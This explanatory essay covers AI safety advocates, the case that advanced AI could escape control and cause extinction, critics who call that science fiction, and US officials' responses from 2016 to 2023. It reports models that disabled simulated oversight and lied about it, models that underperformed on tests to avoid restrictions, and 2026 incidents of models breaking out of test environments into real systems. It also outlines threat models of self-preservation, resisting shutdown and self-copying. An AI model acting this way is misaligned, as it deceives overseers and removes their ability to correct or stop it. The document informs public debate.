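# Why AI safety advocates have been dismissed as science fiction, and how lab executives contest their role in policy

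## The advocates, their warnings and what they ask of governments

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press governments to act on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Their two main concerns are loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, and extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all or nearly all humans. Opponents often call the advocates "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Many of them prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

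For years many officials laughed at these warnings or ignored them. By September 2026 two members of Congress had proposed a ban on AI that surpasses human ability. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that, hours after the two unveiled their bill, the chief executives of two frontier labs told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their executives now speak about the danger to the same governments that the advocates have been trying to reach.

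### From loss of control to extinction

People use "loss of control" to describe different events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, separates an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they give up control. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared the definitions in use and found that some cover failures already happening, while others cover only very advanced systems. People who agree on the facts of an incident can therefore disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

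Most extinction warnings are based on the active form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, sets out the case at length in *The Problem*, which begins with capability. The leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can do, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. Computers run far faster than brains, and engineers can copy and modify AI systems. Once AI does much of AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. The end point is superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science and war.

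The next step in the argument is that a system must keep working towards a goal when something gets in the way if it is to complete long projects. Companies want that persistence because it is useful. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about chess but keeps steering the game towards a win whatever its opponent does.

An AI system can cause trouble if it produces a result that nobody intended. Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts an enormous network of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet tell from those numbers what goals the system has learned. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with its developers' or users' intentions, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives small examples. In one experiment, feedback on answers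 made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but did not improve the answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In a weak system this is a nuisance. MIRI argues that a very capable system could reach almost any goal more easily if it stayed switched on, kept its present goal and gained resources. Shutdown and retraining would be obstacles, and the system could work around them without having a survival instinct. It might also behave well for as long as its developers were testing it. There is laboratory evidence for crude versions of this behavior. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual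 on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

How far such behaviour could go depends on where people deploy the system. A customer-service chatbot has access to very little, but an agent with access to cloud computing might create new computing resources or copy itself to machines outside its developer's reach. Switching off the original would then not stop the copies.

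People might survive a loss of control over AI but be left powerless. MIRI thinks extinction is far more likely, for reasons that involve no malice. Humans could build a second AI with different goals, which would give the first a reason to remove them. They also depend on land, air and sunlight that an AI could use for other purposes. And rapid industrial growth by machines might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, much as builders give no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure as possible methods. MIRI declines to predict the method because it thinks a far more intelligent adversary would find ones we cannot foresee. This position is consistent, but it makes the step from loss of control to extinction the hardest part of the argument to check.

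Many insiders estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom), though nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. MIRI's research leaders put extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has at various times said 10% within twenty years, more than 50%, and 10–20%, and he describes such figures as wild guesses. Some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, so the figures are not directly comparable and are best read as a sign of how worried each speaker is.

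In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require, and recorded deep disagreement among experts about whether they ever would. Incidents disclosed since then have cast some doubt on the first judgement. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and got into real organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These incidents count as losses of control under the broadest definitions, but not under the strict ones, which require that people have no clear way of regaining control.

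### Who the advocates are

Most of the organised advocates work at nonprofits that research or campaign on catastrophic AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of the prominent ones, in 2000 to speed up AI development, but later came to think that AI might be lethal. The institute spent most of the next two decades on technical research. In 2023 it turned towards policy and public communication, having concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development.

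Other groups put most of their effort into persuasion. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy and organised the extinction statement of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, publishes open letters and policy proposals. ControlAI briefs legislators on extinction risk and asks them to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Encode AI, a youth-led group, works on legislation, and its interests extend well beyond extinction risk. It helped to pass a federal law against deepfake pornography and built a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws.

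METR is an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests labs' models or checks their safety practices. It studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced systems, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Critics dispute how independent safety nonprofits in general are of the labs.

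Much of the field's early money came from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best options, because the stakes looked enormous and few people were working on it. The largest funder with this reasoning is Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

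These groups are easy to confuse with the AI ethics camp, whose members also want regulation but stress the harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, lists the two as separate factions in her guide to AI politics, *The AI factions* (2026). Many in the ethics camp think the industry exaggerates the speed of progress, and they have often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction or as a scam that distracts from present harm. The science-fiction charge has thus come from supporters of regulation as well as its opponents.

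### The two statements of 2023

The advocates first reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking to halt all AI research or products already on the market.

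The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the prominent signatories. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

They did sign the next statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. It called for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, along with Hinton and Bengio, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress.

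The two statements probably drew different signatories because the March letter would have stopped the labs' work for six months, whereas the May sentence committed nobody to anything. The May organisers wanted a short statement so that people who disagreed about remedies could still agree in public that the danger was serious. It is good evidence that leading scientists and lab chiefs were willing to sign the warning, but it doesn't show which laws they would accept.

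### What they ask of governments

Advocates' demands run from disclosure to prohibition. From mildest to strongest:

1. Published safety plans. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Encode AI co-sponsored, makes the companies training the most powerful models publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations.
2. Incident reports. Under the same law those companies must tell the state about major safety incidents, and employees who report dangers have legal protection.
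3. Outside audits. An independent evaluator examines the company, so that the public need not take the company's word. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House, would require this.
4. Licensing. A company needs permission before it builds or releases an advanced model. The Future of Life Institute and Encode called for licensing in a joint letter in October 2023.
5. Government shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. Developers would have to keep the technical means to do it, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, explains.
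6. A pause. Labs stop training more powerful systems for a fixed time, as in the March 2023 letter, or until the government has safety rules in place.
7. A ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent one, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

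Advocates often combine measures of different strictness, and some change their demands over time. ControlAI wants a ban and also supports the Kill Switch Act. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023. By 2025 it was calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Sanders–Casar bill combines licensing, a pause and a ban.

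How strong a measure someone supports depends largely on how likely they think disaster is and how much warning they expect. Disclosure rules make sense to someone who is merely unsure, since they produce information and impose only a modest burden. MIRI considers them nearly useless by themselves, because a published plan would not stop a superintelligence once somebody had built one. It also doesn't think that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would be enough. It first wants an international "off switch", under which governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could halt it everywhere.

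### Whether the warning is credible, and who should shape the rules

Disputes over these demands tend to confuse whether AI could escape control and kill people on the scale the advocates describe with who is entitled to shape the rules. When the extinction statement appeared, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy. The question is fair, because executives might gain from regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies instead of the public, but their warning could be true even if their motive were selfish.

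Being right about the danger does not entitle advocates to write the law. The signatories of the pause letter objected that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but the Future of Life Institute is unelected too. California allows outside organisations to co-sponsor bills, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that this put her group in the room while legislators settled details of SB 53. A sceptic could accept every step of the extinction argument and still object to that arrangement. Casar's case for the ban treats the executives' own warnings both as evidence of the danger and as a reason to take the decision away from them. He said Congress cannot let "a few billionaires" develop a technology "that they admit puts countless lives at risk".

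## The argument that AI extinction is science fiction, and the replies

Critics who call AI extinction science fiction are right that the idea has roots in fiction. Storytellers imagined machines overpowering people long before anyone could build a computer, and some of the scientists who first treated the idea as a forecast had ties to fiction. But critics use the phrase to make at least four different claims: that the idea came from stories, that no evidence supports it, that nobody can test it, and that talking about it distracts from the harm AI does now. A good reply to one of these claims can fail to answer the others.

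### From Samuel Butler to the Terminator

The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea of machines taking control in 1863, in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and applied it to the rapid development of machinery, according to Taylor and Dorin, who reviewed early writing on evolving machines. Butler later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, which the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's remark that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled.

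I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its modern form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could improve on itself and leave human intelligence far behind. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But Good thought science fiction sometimes deserved to be taken seriously, and Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for *2001: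 A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts.

Vernor Vinge had closer ties to science fiction, since he was both a mathematician and a science-fiction novelist. He first wrote about the "Singularity", his name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and named physical extinction as one possible consequence. He suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the Singularity's effect first, because those who extrapolated carefully could no longer foresee what would happen after such minds arrived.

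These early forecasts have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

Journalists had linked AI research to fiction since before Good's 1965 paper. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, introduced readers of *Fortune* to the subject through the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. After 1984 journalists could use a better-known image, the killer robot of *The Terminator*. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggests that sensational coverage has given many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of the danger makes them think of Hollywood. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is himself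 an advocate and offers no count of articles or poll of researchers. He does, however, quote a 2009 report by a panel of the AAAI, the field's main professional society. The panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

Researchers' views were less uniform than the panel's report suggests, at least a few years later. In a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to put more priority on reducing AI's risks. Critch and Krueger cite that survey in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and list four things that could impair discussion of the danger: false alarms, party politics,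 secrecy about hazardous information, and association with science fiction. They wrote that people might take planning for safer AI less seriously than its importance warranted if it came to remind them of entertaining stories.

The prediction was cautious and partly described the present. They already write in their preface that fictional depictions in the media deter some academics. They had not measured the effect and thought social scientists might usefully study such problems.

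### "The idea came from stories"

Critics who make this version of the argument claim that people believe AI might exterminate humanity because they met the idea in films and novels. Writers choose plots to entertain, these critics say, regardless of how likely the events are. They conclude that a belief formed this way has no basis and that officials may ignore it.

The history is evidence against the first premise, since Butler started from Darwin and Good from the design of machines. The bigger flaw is that the conclusion judges whether an idea is true by where a person got it, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

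Technologies that appeared in fiction first are a fair test of whether a risk should be dismissed because it resembles science fiction. In *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. An official who had dismissed atomic weapons in the 1930s because they had appeared in a Wells novel would have made a serious error.

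The 1968 film *2001* is the opposite case. In it, Pan Am flies passengers to an orbiting space station (Mind Matters, 2018). Pan Am collapsed in 1991, and no airline flies to orbit today. The film was partly right about its computer, HAL. In January 1997, the month of HAL's fictional birthday, Garfinkel (1997) asked in *2001 Double Take* whether anyone had seen it. Machines that could hold a conversation and interpret pictures did come, about a quarter of a century late.

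Fiction is therefore a poor guide to whether a technology will or won't be built. Two or three cases can't give a success rate, and writers have surely imagined far more devices that never appeared than devices that did. It is more useful to ask whether a technology has a plausible mechanism and someone willing to fund it. Wells based his atomic bomb on the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radioactivity, so scientists could check the physical mechanism, and a government later paid to build the weapon. Passenger flights to orbit broke no law of physics, but nobody could make them profitable. Companies are already spending enormous sums to build superintelligence, so the remaining dispute is about the mechanism.

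The sceptic can still make a weaker argument, that stories make disasters easy to picture and people tend to overrate the likelihood of what they can easily picture. That is a good reason to check the reasoning behind predictions of extinction closely, and it applies equally to stories in which AI cures every disease.

### "There is no evidence for it"

A critic writing in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that AI extinction is too speculative to justify sweeping regulation. The critic was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Sweeping rules need solid evidence, the critic argued, but advocates offer projections that assume AI will keep improving at the same pace or faster. The critic replied that every major research field eventually reaches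 diminishing returns and that AI progress was already slowing. The critic considered the costs of regulation real, citing an estimate that complying with existing AI rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion.

The claim about a slowdown has not held up well, because AI systems kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, including at the research and hacking tasks that matter most to the extinction argument. Even if diminishing returns did arrive, they would not settle the question. As Yampolskiy points out about self-improvement, a limit protects people only if it is below the level at which the system becomes dangerous.

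The claim that there is "no evidence" for AI extinction is close to true of the argument's conclusion but false of the argument as a whole, because some of the steps have evidence behind them. Experiments and incidents in 2025 and 2026 support the claims that AI systems can learn goals nobody intended, that they sometimes work around oversight, and that they can break out of test environments. They give much less support to the claim that such a system could hold out against people determined to stop it. The last step, from lost control to the death of nearly everyone, rests on reasoning alone.

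Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions, any one of which could fail. Simple arithmetic supports him at first. If five steps are independent and each is 80% likely, all five happen about a third of the time. If each is 50% likely, all five happen about 3% of the time.

Advocates reply that the steps aren't independent, because a system capable enough to defeat one safeguard can probably defeat the next. They add that many routes lead to the same end, so blocking one doesn't remove the danger. I doubt either side can calculate a probability that would persuade the other. But even Shermer's arithmetic leaves a several per cent chance of extinction, a level of risk people would not accept from a new drug or a bridge.

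### "Nobody can test it"

Some critics would say that the lack of evidence is permanent, which makes the extinction claim prophecy rather than science. They would argue that a serious factual claim has to rule something out, so that an observation could count against it. The extinction claim is about a system that doesn't exist. If it came true, nobody would be left to record the result, and each year without disaster is consistent with disaster in the next.

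Even Yampolskiy grants part of this. He calls it denial to reject the dangers of existing AI, but uses the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because researchers cannot test the safety of a system that nobody has built. A related objection is that safety research is premature. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Another critic compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The paper also quotes a reply that companies are already paying for the voyage, and that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

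Littman's objection has weakened since 2015, because researchers now have capable systems to experiment on. They can also test parts of the extinction claim separately, such as whether a model resists shutdown, whether it behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching, and whether such behaviour becomes more or less common as models grow more capable. People similarly reason about nuclear war from the measured effects of single weapons, without a trial run.

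MIRI warns that a dangerous system might behave well during testing. If advocates count bad behaviour as proof of the danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment, no test result can count against their claim. They can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would reassure them. That evidence might be a method for reading a model's goals from its internal workings, provided it had correctly exposed models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive.

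### "It distracts from present harms"

This objection can succeed even if the danger is real, because it concerns how a society divides its attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered it from press articles, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it in premises. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
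- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It draws politicians towards laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, then it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of this lacks support. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside many academics and others who had no products to sell. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, while President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The philosophers concede that some distraction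 is possible, since work such as cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so this verdict comes partly from inside the movement. Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experimenters have since tested a narrower question, whether such warnings reduce the public's concern about present harms.

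The complaint is more convincing when it is about money and jobs. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that AI ethics researchers see the extinction camp as better organised, better at recruiting students, and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Members of that camp dispute the imbalance. Still, grant money that goes to one camp can't go to the other, and a minister has a limited number of advisers. The paper also finds that the two camps support many of the same policies and both distrust the companies, and that many people's positions don't fit either camp.

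Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, take a milder view in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They write that the far-future risks sound like science fiction and shouldn't crowd out more immediate concerns. But they also say that nobody should dismiss "the Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand, and that a civilisation can work on more than one problem at a time.

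How much attention the danger deserves depends on how likely it is. Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement about this likelihood is one of the root differences between the camps. One camp thinks uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, while the other thinks the chance of it in the foreseeable future is negligible and so sees any time spent on extinction as wasted. The distraction argument therefore depends on the argument about evidence, and is unlikely to persuade someone who finds the evidence worrying.

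### Where informed people disagree

Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments that don't rely on the science-fiction charge. One is that AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct those failings, so they need not devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. The philosophers reply that the premise becomes trivial if every technological accident counts as a human failing, and that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

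The other argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the power and chips it needs, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any intervention would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could copy itself, hack into weapons systems and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This reply assumes the abilities that define superintelligence, so it won't persuade a critic who doubts that such a system is coming. They have stronger evidence against relying on people to decline to build one. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it and agree to stop, and no leading lab joined the pause that advocates proposed in 2023.

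Disputes like these, about how events would unfold, seem typical. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026. They had two AI models break each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model merge the results. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

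Of the 1,943 conclusions in the corpus, 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same speaker, and found a direct contradiction in 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain after the others were resolved, and compared each type's share of root disagreements with its share of the premises.

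| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but they disagree about how it will develop. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure on the scale of extinction.

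If that is typical, "science fiction" is a misleading description of the quarrel, because it suggests that one side has its facts wrong or isn't serious. The result calls for caution because a podcast host chose the speakers, and few of them were the officials who dismissed the warnings. AI models also classified the disagreements, and people checked only the extraction of arguments. A separate project, in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences, reached a similar conclusion, which makes the main result more believable.

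### "Doomer" and the reasons for dismissal

The word "doomer" predates the debate over AI. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, among people who expected falling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. A 2018 internet meme of a despairing young man made it widely known. Opponents of the AI warnings adopted it as those warnings reached a mass audience. Koçak and colleagues now use it in quotation marks as the counterpart of "boomers", the optimists.

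The label "doomer" describes a person's temperament, whereas "science fiction" criticizes a claim, so "doomer" invites listeners to explain the belief by the believer's gloom. The *City Journal* critic went further and attributed the *AI 2027* forecast to "severe mental illness". "Doomer" also lumps together someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and wants published safety plans with someone who puts it at 95% and wants a worldwide ban.

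Advocates do something similar when they call their critics "deniers", a term Yampolskiy borrows from the disputes over climate change. He attributes the critics' doubts to their salaries, their unfamiliarity with the research, and the threat that a superior machine poses to their self-esteem. Some critics say the advocates have these fears because they are mostly affluent, highly educated white men who have little to fear from AI's present harms. Any of these explanations may be correct for some people, but none helps determine whether AI could escape control.

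Showing that the science-fiction charge is a weak argument doesn't explain why people accepted it. An official who made the charge may have sincerely doubted the forecasts, never heard the case for them, or feared looking foolish in front of colleagues, and would have used the same words each time. Koçak and colleagues expressly decline to say why their speakers argue as they do, since what people say in public may differ from what persuaded them. Only evidence about particular officials could separate these explanations, such as what they said before the warnings became respectable and whether they changed their minds once someone explained the argument.

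## How US officials and legislators spoke of the danger, 2016 to mid-2026

By 2016 at the latest, US officials had encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Over the next ten years, some joked about it. More often, they treated it as a problem for a later decade, or spoke instead about related dangers that committees and agencies already dealt with, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs or competition with China. A few discussed the risk as advocates described it, mostly after the spring of 2023.

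### The Obama White House and the first Senate hearing

The Obama administration set out its view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council described an intelligence explosion much as Good had. In the bad version, it wrote, people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It added that such a scenario had long been a subject of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it.

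The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks, was decades away. It also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and pay for research on future systems.

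The council argued for this postponement. Its argument is reasonable for research funding, which is useful whether or not the danger is real. It doesn't work for licensing, a pause or a power to shut models down, because those measures are burdensome and make sense mainly if the danger is real. The timing was also less certain than the verdict suggests. In a footnote, the council acknowledged that expert estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030, then only fourteen years away, to centuries later.

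The council knew some of the advocates' work when it reached its verdict. It discussed the research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper that Amodei co-wrote, and cited a MIRI paper on famous AI predictions, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He also said that he and his colleagues had spoken to people like Elon Musk who were concerned.

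On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired Congress's first hearing devoted to AI. His opening remarks, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with economic growth, privacy and the possibility that China or Russia would overtake the United States. He mentioned "potential threats" but did not name loss of control.

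Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, reported that Cruz later asked the witnesses how concerned people should be about AI, then put the question as a joke: "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the films. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab, answered seriously that there was a lot of hyperbole, especially in Hollywood, and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. But he thought it worth working out right away how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

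Someone on the committee also brought up Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). One witness was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit that Musk co-chaired. Brockman put general AI "ten to a hundred years away" and thought it more important to work on questions people could already answer. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he did urge the government and industry to consider safety early, since the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and people were still dealing with the consequences. But he asked Congress only for research funding, better measurement of progress and regular meetings with industry, not for any rules.

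So the senators were hardly overruling the experts by not pursuing the matter. They seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016).

### IBM's letter and Musk's warning, 2017

On 27 June 2017 David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson business, wrote to Congress about AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*. He was about to brief a new group of House members interested in the technology. In the letter he complained of "fearful prophets" who imagined huge job losses or an AI "overlord" controlling humanity, according to Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*, a hostile commentary that quotes the letter at length. Kenny said that people who did the science and applied it, as IBM had, could see that the technology didn't support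 such fears. He thought the real disaster would be to abandon or inhibit AI before it reached its potential.

That is an appeal to expertise, but there were experts on the other side too. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Gizmodo that the "fearful prophets" included Turing and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. He suspected that IBM had staked the company on AI and feared taxes and restrictions. Kenny did oppose a tax on automation in the same letter. The episode is good evidence of what a large company wanted legislators to think, but little evidence of whether they agreed.

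Less than three weeks later Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He argued that regulators usually wait until something has gone wrong, and that with AI that would be too late. He asked the government to begin by getting "insight" into the state of research. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* describes Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada grinning as he asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people, and that jobs weren't his main worry.

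The governors disagreed about what to do. Doug Ducey of Arizona said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". John Hickenlooper of Colorado told NPR in *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that he had thought about Musk's talk more than anything else he heard that weekend, and that "you could have heard a pin drop". He also believed everyone was "spellbound", but this was a guess about other people, and Ducey apparently did not share the feeling.

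Musk had warned about AI itself. Within three days Hickenlooper, a sympathetic governor, was retelling the warning largely as a story about cybersecurity and infrastructure. When NPR asked him about the threat, he talked about weapons and about shutting off a city's electricity or water. Governors have emergency plans for blackouts, so this was a threat he could act on.

In *Elon Musk* (2017), NPR's technology correspondent, Aarti Shahani, said that plenty of people in Silicon Valley were rolling their eyes at Musk and that AI was far from anything like *The Terminator*. "That's reassuring," the host replied, and the transcript marks laughter. When he asked whether this meant that political leaders needn't worry about AI taking over the world, Shahani said it didn't, but she told them to pay attention to which companies were stockpiling data.

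In September 2018, a House subcommittee published *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), a report that shares its title with the third Terminator film. Its first finding was that AI was "an immature technology".

### Laughter in the briefing room, March 2023

The best-known case of ridicule came at the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and said a comprehensive process was under way.

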